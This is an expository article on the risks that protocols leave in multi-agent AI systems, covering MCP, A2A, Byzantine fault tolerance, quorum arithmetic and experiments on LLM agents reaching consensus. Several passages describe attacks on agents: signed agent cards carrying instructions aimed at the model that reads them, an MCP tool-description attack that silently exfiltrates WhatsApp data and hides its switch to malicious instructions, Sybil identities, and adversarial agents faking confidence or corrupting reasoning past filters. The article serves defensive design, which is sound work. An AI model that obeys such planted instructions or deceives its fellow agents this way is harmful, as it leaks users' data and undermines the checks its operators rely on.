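# Risks that protocols cannot remove in distributed multi-agent systems

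## What a protocol guarantees and what risk it leaves

A distributed system is a group of programs, usually on separate machines, that work together by exchanging messages. A protocol is the set of rules for which messages each member sends, in what form and order, and how it acts on the ones it receives. Engineers have long used protocols to keep databases and payment networks running when some of their machines fail. Since late 2024, software companies have also been writing protocols for AI agents, which now buy things, change files and hand work to one another. A good protocol can keep such a system working correctly even when a member breaks down or sends false information, but it cannot make the system safe in every respect because of the form that protocol guarantees take.

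An agent is a program that chooses its own actions and exchanges messages with other agents. Most new agents run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. A chatbot can write a travel plan, while an agent checks the weather, buys the tickets and books the hotel (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication*). Every agent has an operator, a person or organisation that can run, configure, update or replace it, or that holds its keys. One company may operate all the agents in a system, or the agents may belong to competitors that share little beyond the protocol.

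### The agent protocols in use

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to give AI applications one standard way to reach tools and data. In the MCP specification, the AI application is a host, and connectors inside it, called clients, exchange messages with servers. A server offers data, prompt templates or tools (functions that the model can run). For example, one server might connect to a company's accounts database and another to its email.

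The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) was released on 28 July 2026. At the time, its maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The largest change was the removal of sessions. Each request now carries its own protocol version, client identity and list of client capabilities, so any copy of a server can answer it without a record of earlier requests. The maintainers are aiming to release the next version on 30 March 2027.

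Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for messages between agents. Google launched it in April 2025, and the first stable version came out in March 2026. In August 2026 it joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. More than 150 organisations support the standard, some of them direct competitors, according to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026).

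What A2A standardises comes down to four objects, as Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, describes it:

- an agent card, a file that gives the agent's name, its skills, its network address and the login method it expects;
- a task, meaning one piece of delegated work, which carries an identifier and a state such as working, completed or failed;
- a message, made of text, raw data, links or structured fields;
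- an artifact, which is whatever the task produced.

A2A is designed on the assumption that the remote agent is opaque. A client agent can see the other agent's card, the task and the states the task passes through, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. This lets rival companies' agents work together without exposing their internals, but it also means that a client cannot use A2A to find out how the other agent reached its result.

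The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* recommends MCP for tools and A2A for communication between agents, and one program often uses both. Neither standard includes a voting procedure that still works when one of the voting agents is dishonest. A system that needs such a procedure has to add it.

### Four agents and an invoice

Suppose a company uses four AI agents, each from a different supplier, to check incoming invoices. Each agent compares an invoice with the company's orders and delivery records and, if it finds the invoice in order, signs it with its own cryptographic key. A payment program releases the money once it has valid signatures from three of the four agents.

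The four agents are replicas, which do the same job so that the system survives if some of them fail. The quorum, the number of agents that must agree before the system acts, is three. The company wants the system to withstand one faulty agent, and what that requires depends on the type of fault. An agent with a crash fault stops and sends nothing more, while an agent with a Byzantine fault may behave in any way. It might sign invoices that it never checked, or tell one agent that it approves an invoice and another that it refuses. Byzantine faults include an attacker taking control of an agent and an ordinary software error that happens to produce strange messages. A protocol designed for Byzantine faults has the advantage of not needing to distinguish between these causes, but it still works only up to a fault threshold (*f*), here one agent.

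To judge whether the system works, someone must first write a specification that states precisely which properties it must have and under what assumptions. This is harder than it looks, even for a simple program. In *QED at Large*, a survey of machine-checked proofs about software, Ringer, Sergey and colleagues (2020) start with a toy program that decides whether a string of letters fits a pattern, and they first have to define "fits". Even after finishing a proof, they acknowledge that they may have made mistakes, and they guard against these by connecting their program to a separately developed theory of such patterns. The invoice agents need a similar definition of "in order", but there is no textbook definition to use.

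Specifications contain two kinds of property, safety and liveness. A safety property requires that some bad event never happens, for example that no payment leaves with fewer than three signatures. Any violation happens at a definite moment, so an auditor could point to the transfer that broke the rule. A liveness property requires that some good event eventually happens, for example that the company eventually pays every invoice the agents approve. An auditor can never point to a moment when this property failed, because the payment might still come later. A useful system needs both kinds, since a program that never paid anyone would still satisfy the safety property.

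### If the assumptions hold, the property holds

Every protocol guarantee has the form "if assumptions A hold, then property P holds." For the invoice system, A might contain four assumptions.

- At most one of the four agents is faulty.
- Nobody but the agent itself can sign with an agent's key.
- Messages between working members eventually arrive.
- The payment program counts signatures correctly and has the right list of keys.

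Under these assumptions, the protocol has the safety property that at least two working agents must have approved any payment, because a payment needs three signatures on the same invoice and at most one can come from a faulty agent. It also has a liveness property. At least three agents are working, so if all of them approve an invoice, their signatures eventually reach the payment program and make up the quorum, whatever the remaining agent does.

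In this argument, an agent is "working" if it follows the rules and signs only the invoices that pass its own check, even if that check is poor.

Signed agent cards in A2A have the same structure on a smaller scale. An agent's operator signs the card, and a client verifies the signature before it sends any work to the address on the card. If the signing key is secret and the client has fetched the right public key, the client learns only that nobody has altered the card since its owner signed it. Ghumare writes in the second part of the same guide that signing fixes the card's integrity but not identity, so the client must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key. A card with a valid signature can also have harmful contents. Security researchers have described cards whose descriptions and example prompts contain instructions aimed at the model that reads them, and the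 owner of such a card can sign it like any other.

Much of A concerns equipment that the protocol uses but does not check. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* defines the term as all the hardware, firmware and software mechanisms that together enforce a security policy. For a protocol, it is useful to widen the term slightly to cover everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold but that the protocol does not check. In the invoice system, this includes the signing software, the processors, the list of valid keys and the payment program. Four agents check each invoice, but a single payment program counts their signatures, and an error in it could release money that no agent had approved.

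The protocol guarantees that one faulty agent cannot release money by itself or block a payment that the other three approve. It leaves the risk that the invoice is fake, that the goods did not arrive, that the four agents make the same mistake, or that the people who hold the keys are dishonest.

### Where the remaining risk comes from

Residual risk is the "portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied", according to the shortest definition in NIST's *residual risk* entry. It therefore depends on which measures are applied, and adding one changes it. When the measure is a protocol, the "if A then P" form of its guarantee shows where to look for the remaining risk.

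Let H be some particular harm within a year, say the payment of a fraudulent invoice. When H occurs, the assumptions either held or did not, and if they held, the property either held or did not. The probability of H is therefore a sum of three terms:

Pr(H) = Pr(H and not A) + Pr(H and A and P) + Pr(H and A and not P)

A correct guarantee rules out the case in which A holds and P fails, so the last term is zero, though it may be very small rather than zero for protocols that depend on random choices. The other two terms remain even if the proof is flawless. They cover harm after an assumption fails and harm while every assumption and the property hold.

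A thief who breaks the assumptions by copying three agents' keys can pay any invoice. With two stolen keys, the thief needs only one working agent to approve a false invoice, instead of the two the guarantee required. The messages may look normal because the signatures are valid. But a failed assumption does not always lead to harm. If two agents crash in the same week, the only effect may be that some payments are delayed. The probability that A fails is therefore an upper limit on this part of the risk, and the actual risk is often much lower.

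Harm can also occur when the protocol's guarantee holds. Suppose a fraudster copies a real contractor's invoice and changes only the bank account number. The agents check the amount and the order number against the company's records, find that both match, and sign. The company then pays the fraudster, even though no agent has broken a rule, no key has leaked, and at least two working agents have approved the invoice, as the safety property requires.

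Security researchers have demonstrated something close to this with MCP. The US National Security Agency (NSA) describes the demonstration in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). The researchers connected one client to two servers, a trusted one for WhatsApp messages and a malicious one. The malicious server's tool description led the client to hand over the user's WhatsApp data without notifying the user or getting approval. To hide this better, the server advertised a harmless instruction at installation and switched to the malicious one after its second use. The researchers did not have to break the protocol, because tool descriptions are an ordinary part of MCP.

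### Bugs and omissions

A protocol bug is a case in which the assumptions hold but the promised property still fails. Such failures are not part of residual risk as meant here, because a better protocol can remove them. For example, if the invoice agents signed only the invoice number and not the amount, one faulty agent could collect signatures from two working agents for an invoice of €1,000, add its own, and present all three with a demand for €100,000. The company would then make a payment that no working agent approved, even though only one agent was faulty, as assumed. Having the agents sign the whole invoice removes this problem entirely.

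The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) contains a repair of this kind. An MCP client may deal with several authorisation servers, which issue codes for access, and an attacker could exploit a client that confused one server with another. Under the new rules, an authorisation server should identify itself in its reply, and the client must check that identity before it redeems a code. The maintainers describe this as closing a "mix-up hole".

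An omission occurs when a protocol meets its specification, but harm results because the specification leaves out a property it could have included. For example, the NSA notes that MCP does not itself ensure that a repeated request has no further effect. If an agent sends a payment request, loses the reply and tries again, the company may pay twice. The fix is to add a property, such as at most one payment per invoice number, and to change the protocol so that it holds. The NSA also found in May 2026 that the core MCP specification did not require access tokens to expire, although some drafts recommended it. Ghumare lists four gaps in A2A, including the lack of a standard registry of agents and of any agreed meaning for the skills that agents advertise. Payment settlement is also outside the A2A standard, and Google Cloud and PayPal are filling part of that gap with a separate Agent Payments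 Protocol.

Even fuller specifications contain requirements they cannot enforce. One principle in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification is that users must understand and consent to all data access and operations. A message can record that someone clicked "allow", but it is hard to imagine a message format that could establish that the person understood. The maintainers acknowledge in the specification that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", and they ask developers who build on MCP to handle consent and access control instead.

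The line between an omission and a risk that no protocol can remove is not always sharp, and the invoice with the altered bank account is close to it. The company could extend the specification to require agents to check each account number against a register of known accounts. This would be worth doing, and it would stop this particular fraud. But the stronger property, that money goes only to the contractor's own account, would depend on a new assumption that the register is accurate. A fraudster who first persuaded a clerk to update the register would still get three signatures. The extension would therefore make the fraud harder, but it would also move part of the remaining risk from the term of the sum that covers harm while the guarantee holds to the term that covers harm after an assumption fails.

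## Byzantine fault tolerance and its threshold

The invoice company uses four agents to withstand one faulty one. Three might seem enough, since two working agents can always outvote a faulty one. The reason they are not goes back to Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), who gave Byzantine faults their name. They imagined generals of the Byzantine army camped around an enemy city, able to communicate only by messenger, with traitors among them. A commanding general sends an order to the lieutenants, and a solution has to meet two conditions:

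- all loyal lieutenants obey the same order;
- if the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order the commander sent.

### Three members and one traitor

Three payment agents can stand in for the generals. Agent A reads an invoice and tells B and C either "pay" or "hold", and B and C then tell each other what they heard from A. B knows which messages come from C, but the messages are unsigned, so B has no proof of what A told C.

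Suppose C is faulty. A tells B and C "pay", and C falsely reports to B that A said "hold". B now has "pay" from A and "hold" from C. Since A is working, the second condition requires B to pay.

Now suppose that A is faulty and C is working. A tells B "pay" and tells C "hold", and C truthfully tells B that A said "hold". B has received the same messages as before, so it has to pay. But C has "hold" from A and "pay" from B, which is what it would receive if A were working and B were lying, so C has to hold. The two working agents act differently, which breaks the first condition.

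Extra rounds of messages do not help, because the faulty agent can keep the two situations looking alike. Lamport and colleagues proved that with unsigned messages a solution exists only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. A group therefore needs at least four members to tolerate one traitor, seven to tolerate two, and 3*f* + 1 to tolerate *f*.

Signatures remove this ambiguity. C can no longer invent a "hold" from A, because it cannot forge A's signature. If A signs both orders, B and C discover the conflict when they compare messages, and both can fall back on "hold". With unforgeable messages, the generals' problem has a solution for any number of generals and traitors. But the solution relies on a time limit, since B has to know how long to wait before concluding that C has no conflicting order to show.

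### Why quorums have to overlap

Many systems that use signatures still need 3*f* + 1 members because their designers do not want correctness to depend on messages arriving on time. In these systems, the requirement follows from an argument about quorums.

Let *n* be the number of replicas, *f* the largest number that may be faulty, and *q* the quorum. Faulty replicas may never answer, so the system can count on only *n* − *f* votes, and *q* can be no larger than that. Any two quorums share at least 2*q* − *n* members. If all the shared members could be faulty, they could vote for one decision in one quorum and for a conflicting decision in the other. The overlap therefore has to contain at least *f* + 1 members:

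2*q* − *n* ≥ *f* + 1

Setting *q* to its largest possible value, *n* − *f*, gives *n* − 2*f* ≥ *f* + 1, or *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1. With exactly 3*f* + 1 replicas, the quorum is 2*f* + 1, and two quorums share at least 2(2*f* + 1) − (3*f* + 1) = *f* + 1 members. At most *f* of these are faulty, so at least one is correct, and a correct replica does not vote for two conflicting decisions. *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2019) calls the two requirements quorum availability (enough correct replicas exist to form a quorum) and quorum intersection (any two quorums share a correct replica).

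For the payment agents, *f* is 1, *n* is 4 and the quorum is 3. Suppose the faulty agent, D, tries to make the company pay the same invoice twice, into two different accounts. A, B and D sign the version with the first account. D needs two signatures besides its own for the second version, and at least one must come from A or B because C is the only other agent. If working agents sign only one version of each invoice, the second version can't reach a quorum. A quorum of two would let D approve one payment with A and the other with B, while a quorum of four would let D block every payment by staying silent.

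A quorum of 2*f* + 1 is large enough only when *n* is exactly 3*f* + 1. In a larger group, that many votes is a smaller share of the total, so two opposing sides may both reach it. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) describes such a failure in its own protocol. Eight honest agents judged a scientific claim and split 5–3 for "insufficient evidence". Two Byzantine agents then voted "support", which produced a 5–5 tie, and the published tie-break rule favoured "support". The protocol therefore issued a valid certificate for a verdict that most of the honest agents had rejected. It had required five matching votes, or 2*f* + 1 for *f* = 2, but by the inequality above ten agents need seven. Instead of raising the quorum to seven, Xu and colleagues changed four lines to make the protocol check that one verdict was ahead.

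### What depends on timing

The payment agents have no procedure for ending a disagreement. If two of them approve an invoice, one refuses it and one is silent, the invoice stays pending. A consensus protocol makes the working members agree on one value, even if they started with different ones. Whether it is guaranteed to finish depends on what its designers assume about timing.

A synchronous system has a known upper limit on how long a message takes and on how far one member can lag behind another. An asynchronous system has no such limits, so its members cannot tell whether a silent member has crashed or is slow. If they wait for it, they may wait forever, but if they go on without it, its message may arrive later and turn out to have mattered.

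Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1982; journal version 1985) that every deterministic consensus protocol for an asynchronous system has some possible run that never ends, even if the only fault is that one member may crash. The proof of this result, usually called FLP, first shows that there is always a starting state in which both outcomes are still possible. It then shows that some order of message deliveries leads from there to another undecided state, without any message being lost. Repeating this step keeps the system undecided forever. A protocol that makes random choices can reduce the probability of running forever to zero, but it still has no deadline.

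FLP is a result about liveness, so it leaves open the possibility of a protocol that never does anything wrong and finishes when conditions are good. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) supplied the assumption under which engineers build such protocols. In one version of partial synchrony, limits on delay exist but nobody knows them in advance. In another, used in *Revisiting Optimal Resilience of Fast Byzantine Consensus (Extended Version)* (2021), the limit is known but holds only after some unknown moment, called the global stabilisation time. The citation for the 1988 paper's 2007 Dijkstra Prize credited it with the insight that safety can hold at all times while progress comes in stable periods. For the payment agents, this would mean that a network outage can delay payments but cannot cause a duplicate payment.

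A stronger timing assumption reduces the number of members needed. *Efficient Synchronous Byzantine Consensus* (Abraham, Devadas and colleagues, 2017) combines signatures with a known limit on delay and needs only 2*f* + 1 replicas. After waiting out the limit, a replica can be sure that its message has reached every working replica, so it learns something even from silence. Three payment agents could then withstand one Byzantine fault. However, a late message can now break safety, whereas under the weaker assumption it only delayed progress. With AI agents, the limit also has to cover the model's reasoning time, which varies a good deal between requests.

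| Timing assumption | Signatures | Members needed for *f* Byzantine faults | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known limit on delay | No | 3*f* + 1 | Lamport and colleagues |
| Known limit on delay | Yes | Any number, for passing on one commander's order | Lamport and colleagues |
| Known limit on delay | Yes | 2*f* + 1, for a replicated service | Abraham and colleagues |
| Limit holds eventually | Yes | 3*f* + 1 | Xu and colleagues |
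| No limit | Either | No deterministic protocol is sure to finish, even with one crash | Fischer and colleagues |

### What agreement does not promise

Neither of the two conditions for the generals requires the order to be a good one. A loyal commander can order a hopeless attack, and the protocol will ensure that every loyal lieutenant joins it. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) states this as a theorem for agents that vote on proposed actions. It constructs a run with no Byzantine members, in which every signature is genuine and the protocol finishes as it should, yet an invalid action receives a valid certificate. This can happen whenever a quorum of rule-following agents misjudges the action. In an example from *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), an agent proposes a command that deletes the active backups, and a consensus protocol correctly copies it to every machine.

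The guarantee also covers at most *f* faulty agents. If C and D are both faulty, they can sign one version of an invoice with A and another with B, and the company pays twice. An auditor who later compared the two payments could identify C and D from their double signatures, but the money would already be gone. C and D can also both go silent, in which case the company pays nobody.

The formula gives the largest number of faults, *f*, that a group of a given size can withstand, but it does not show that *f* is a realistic limit on how many members will fail. Four agents can withstand one fault whether their suppliers are excellent or careless, so the claim that at most one will fail has to come from evidence about the agents.

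### One party posing as many

Counting faulty members makes sense only if the members are really separate. In a Sybil attack, one party joins a system under many identities and so controls many votes.

Suppose anyone may join a network of 100 honest agents, and its threshold *f* grows with its membership. An attacker who registers 50 agents brings the total to 150 and *f* to 49, so the guarantee no longer holds. An attacker who registers 201 agents, for a total of 301, can form a quorum alone. Registering them may take little more than a script, since each can be a copy of the same program.

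Signatures do not stop one party from posing as many members, because each false member can have its own valid key. Nor do signed agent cards in A2A, because one owner can sign a thousand cards. Businesses usually rely on a closed list of members, checked outside the protocol by means such as contracts and company registers. Open blockchains typically tie voting power to an expensive resource, such as computing power or deposited money, so that extra identities bring no extra votes. The threshold then becomes an assumption about who owns that resource. A closed list has a similar weakness, since the company's four suppliers could all be reselling one firm's agent.

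### Why language-model agents fit the theory badly

Byzantine protocols usually run a service on several machines through state machine replication. The replicas start in the same state and execute the same commands in the same order. If each command has only one possible result, working replicas remain identical, as *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) explains. A client that receives *f* + 1 matching replies can then be sure that at least one came from a working replica. He and Yu point out that this determinism allows a protocol to settle only the order of the commands and leave each replica to execute them.

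Language models normally generate text partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently, and models from four suppliers will differ even more. A mismatch between two replies is therefore no longer a sign that either agent is faulty.

To compare answers by meaning instead of exact text, Xu and colleagues converted each agent's answer into a vector and measured the angles between vectors. Their filter accepted answers within about 37 degrees of a central one. Half of the honest answers lay more than 30 degrees from the centre of their group, and a tenth lay more than 57 degrees away. They then wrote 40 attacks that kept the honest verdict but corrupted the reasoning behind it. These lay at typical distances of 33 to 49 degrees, well within the honest spread, and the filter accepted 90% of the more evasive ones. A filter strict enough to stop them would also have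 rejected many honest answers.

The result depended on the output format. When Xu and colleagues replaced free text with a tighter format, the honest answers varied about twenty times less and the attacks stood out. The invoice agents benefit in the same way because they sign a fixed record with an amount and an account number. But their signatures then cover only the verdict, so two agents could approve an invoice for incompatible reasons and the record would not show it.

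Language-model agents also change their answers after reading each other's. In older protocols such as Paxos, a value that a majority has accepted stays accepted. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) gives the example of three agents that answer a mathematics problem with 17, 17 and 13. The majority answer is 17, but an agent may revise its answer in the next round. Groups settled after 2.0 to 2.3 rounds on easier problems and after an average of 4.1 rounds on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. A system that acts on the first majority may therefore act on an answer that its agents were about to drop.

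An agent that misreads an invoice and signs it sends the same message as an agent that an attacker controls. If honest mistakes count as faults towards *f*, the threshold is easy to exceed. Suppose each of the four agents misjudges 5% of invoices, independently of the others. Two or more will be wrong on 1.4% of invoices, or about one in 70, even without an attacker. Correlated mistakes would raise the number of wrong approvals further.

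He and Yu propose counting faulty members and mistaken ones separately. They keep *f* for members that may do anything, and add a limit *e* on the number of rule-following members that wrongly approve the same invalid action. A false invoice can collect up to *f* + *e* signatures, so the quorum has to be larger than that sum. With *f* = 1 and a quorum of three, the payment agents can tolerate one mistaken approval in addition to the faulty agent. This seems to describe AI agents better than the classical model does, but *e* is a statistical estimate for a particular set of models and tasks, and an attacker who can choose the task may find cases where it is too low.

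### Can language models agree by talking?

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of agents a task that a few lines of ordinary code could solve. Each honest agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50, and they must all settle on any one of those starting numbers. In every round, each agent sends all the others a number and a justification, then votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two-thirds vote to stop, and it fails if they haven't done so within 50 rounds. If no agent is faulty, ordinary programs could finish in one round by all adopting the lowest number.

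Even with no faulty agents, the language models reached a valid agreement in only 41.6% of 600 runs. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four agents succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of sixteen in 33.3%. Qwen3-14B succeeded 59.1% of the time when its prompt warned that Byzantine agents might be present, and 75.4% of the time without the warning.

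Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones, running each setup 25 times. A single Byzantine agent made the success rate collapse. The honest agents always had enough votes to end the game by themselves, but most failed runs timed out, and few ended on an invalid value. The attackers were weaker than the theory allows, since they had to send everyone the same message and could not pose as other agents. Both models are small and belong to one family from 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

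In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) found similar failures in settings where classical theory guarantees that some algorithm converges. Changing the randomness of the models or giving them more rounds did not fix the problem. Adding filters from the classical theory improved agreement, by an amount that depended on how the agents were connected.

These results favour having ordinary code run the protocol while the model only supplies a judgement, such as "sign" or "refuse". The agreement guarantee then depends on code that follows the rules exactly. The judgement can still be wrong, and researchers have proposed several schemes for choosing a good answer when some agents give bad ones.

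### Choosing the best answer

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) presents DecentLLMs, a scheme with no leader for an attacker to target. Worker agents write answers, and evaluator agents score every answer on five criteria. The system combines each answer's scores by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the score vectors, which a few extreme scores cannot move very far. It then selects the answer with the highest combined score. The scheme assumes secure signatures, a known limit on delay, and an honest majority in both groups of agents.

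DecentLLMs chose the correct answer to 71 of 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Jo and Park compare this with 64 for voting with a two-thirds quorum and 50 for majority voting. They did not run the two voting systems, but calculated these scores by assuming that each system would accept an answer of a certain rank among those the workers had written.

The test of dishonest evaluators is more informative. With eight honest evaluators and up to six dishonest ones, the scheme still chose a correct answer. With seven dishonest ones, it chose the dishonest worker's answer, although honest evaluators were still in the majority. This failure is consistent with the paper's formal condition, which allows only six dishonest evaluators out of fifteen, but summarizing that condition as "an honest majority" overstates what the scheme tolerates. The honest evaluators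 also made mistakes. In one example, a wrong answer scored 83.0 and a correct one 55.6.

Jo and Park's 2025 paper presents a system and experiments. It does not prove that Byzantine robustness for LLM-based agents requires new ways of verifying them, although Chu (2026) writes in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that it does.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that their method, CP-WBFT, gave correct group answers when six of seven agents were Byzantine, a fault rate of 85.7%. The classical limit for a group of seven is two Byzantine agents. In CP-WBFT, every agent gives a confidence score with its answer. Agents adopt answers from neighbours with higher scores than their own, and the group then picks the answer with the highest average confidence.

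In one version, each score was the agent's stated confidence. In the other, a small classifier estimated from the model's internal activations whether the answer was right. With the classifier, the group answered every question correctly in both mathematics and a safety test, for every network layout. With stated confidence, it answered 90–100% of the mathematics questions correctly but only 20–40% of the safety questions.

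The six "Byzantine" agents were ordinary weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo beside an honest GPT-4o-mini, rather than deliberately deceptive ones. Zheng and colleagues used only ten questions per task, chosen so that strong models would tend to succeed and weak ones to fail. In the runs with the classifier, exactly one of the seven agents was right at the start, and the method had to identify that agent.

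CP-WBFT can pass the classical limit without contradicting the theorem because it also assumes that confidence scores are truthful, even those of faulty members. If a reliable signal marks the right answer, one correct agent is enough. But a Byzantine member in the classical sense may lie about anything, including its confidence. Reading confidence from activations makes lying harder, but it requires access to every agent's internals. A2A lets competitors' agents work together without such access, and an operator who did provide activations could falsify them.

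In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) made this criticism of self-reported confidence and tested it. They put one adversarial agent among four strong and two weak ones and had it give a weak model's answers with a stated confidence of 1.0. On 100 mathematics problems, with every agent connected to every other, the strong agents' accuracy under CP-WBFT fell from 81% to 50%. On problems from AIME 2025 it fell from 78% to zero.

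In Lee and colleagues' own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, each agent ignores what the others say about themselves and scores their answers itself. It discards up to a fixed number of the lowest-scoring answers, provided they score below its own, and then revises its answer using the rest. On the same 100 problems, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 81% to 78%. They also ran a harder test on problems from the HMMT mathematics competition, with four strong agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol and three adversaries. After six rounds, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 100% to 10% under CP-WBFT and to 93% under Self-Anchored Consensus, so under either method they would have done better without listening to other agents.

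Three adversaries out of seven is also above the classical limit, so Self-Anchored Consensus needs its own extra assumption that an agent can recognise a good answer when it receives one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent could reject correct answers and stay wrong. Their adversaries only replayed a weak model's answers and did not try to persuade the agents scoring them. The assumption is easier to accept for competition mathematics, where an agent can check a solution step by step, than for invoices. An agent that cannot tell a forged invoice from a real one will probably not be much better at judging another agent's opinion of it.

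## When agents fail together

The invoice company uses four agents, expecting that at most one will be wrong at a time. Whether that is reasonable depends on how often each agent errs and whether the agents tend to err on the same invoices. People who estimate this kind of risk usually measure the error rates and assume that the errors are independent, meaning that one agent's mistake doesn't change how likely another's is.

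Suppose each agent misjudges 1% of invoices, independently of the others. The chance that exactly *k* of *n* agents misjudge the same invoice is

C(*n*, *k*) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* agents out of *n*. With four agents, the chances of two, three and four errors add up to about 0.00059, so the number of wrong agents passes the threshold of one on 59 invoices in 100,000. If the company finds this too high, it can add three agents. A group of seven tolerates two faults, and three or more of the seven err together on only about 3.4 invoices in 100,000. The extra agents have cut the rate 17-fold.

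Now suppose that a tenth of each agent's errors come from one cause that affects them all. For example, all the suppliers may have built on the same language model, which misreads a certain invoice layout. On 0.1% of invoices every agent then errs at once. On the rest, each agent errs separately about 0.9% of the time, so its overall error rate is still 1%. If *B* is the chance that separate errors alone pass the threshold, then

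Pr(more than *f* agents err) = 0.001 + 0.999 × *B*

| | Four agents, two or more wrong | Seven agents, three or more wrong | Gain from the extra agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors independent | 0.00059 | 0.000034 | 17-fold |
| One error in ten shared | 0.0015 | 0.0010 | 1.4-fold |

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several agents fail from one shared cause. Such failures set a minimum risk, here 0.001, that adding agents cannot lower. A much smaller overlap is enough to make the estimate for seven agents too low. If they share only one error in 300, they pass the threshold about twice as often.

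Exceeding the threshold voids the protocol's guarantee, but does not by itself cause harm. Two agents that wrongly refuse a genuine invoice only delay it. Two that wrongly approve a false one cannot get it paid on their own, because the payment program needs three signatures. If each agent approves 1% of false invoices independently, three or more approve the same one about four times in a million. If a tenth of each agent's errors instead come from a shared cause that affects all four agents at once, this happens about 1,000 times in a million. The shared cause makes failures 2.5 times as likely to exceed the threshold, but makes the company about 250 times as likely to pay a false invoice.

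### Programs written separately

Software engineers tested the assumption of independence long before AI agents existed. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority output. By the 1980s, the wing-flap controls of the Airbus A310 and railway signalling around Gothenburg used a two-program form of this method. The signalling system compared the two programs' results and switched the lights to red if they differed, which is safe only if the programs do not make the same mistake.

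For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write the same program without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. It checked 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program.

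Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

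About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program, and all the common faults they had examined appeared in programs from both universities. One of these was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the other two may lie in the same direction or in opposite directions, and more than one student handled only one of these cases. This fault caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did.

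Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, complained that critics had described their work inaccurately. They had concluded only that an N-version system may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that the technique never works. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, went further and argued that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs.

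Mistakes can coincide even when the programmers have nothing in common, simply because some inputs are hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, restates a model of this effect by Eckhardt and Lee for a builder that makes a flaw and a verifier that misses it:

Pr(flaw escapes) = (average flaw rate) × (average miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the builder and the verifier tend to do badly on the same inputs. Suppose the payment agents each have an error rate of 0.1% on the 90% of invoices that are easy and 9.1% on the 10% that are hard, and that they err independently on any given invoice. Each agent still errs on 1% of invoices overall, but two or more of the four now err together on 0.44%, over seven times the rate in the first calculation. With seven agents, three or more err together on 0.20% of invoices, a little less than half the rate with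 four.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

N-version programming stayed rare partly because it meant paying to write a program several times. Coding agents have made this cheap, so Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with the same specification in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and each wrote one program. Of these programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

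The failures were again far from independent. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting still helped, however. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and counted the inputs on which at least two members of a group failed. Groups failed in this way on an average of 131 inputs, while single programs failed on an average of 387. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs.

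Much of this improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and accounted for 56% of all failures by the 48 programs. Voting did little against the mistake that many programs shared. At the 95th percentile, single programs failed on 429 inputs and groups failed on 419, which was also the total for the worst group.

Many programs made the same geometrical mistake. Two of the fifteen conditions require the smallest circle that contains three points, but these programs used the circle that passes through all three, which is much larger than necessary when the points form a long, flat triangle. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several tools. Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson had blamed the programmers' weak grasp of geometry and computer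 arithmetic. Under either explanation, another supplier would have worked from the same specification and had to solve the same geometry problem.

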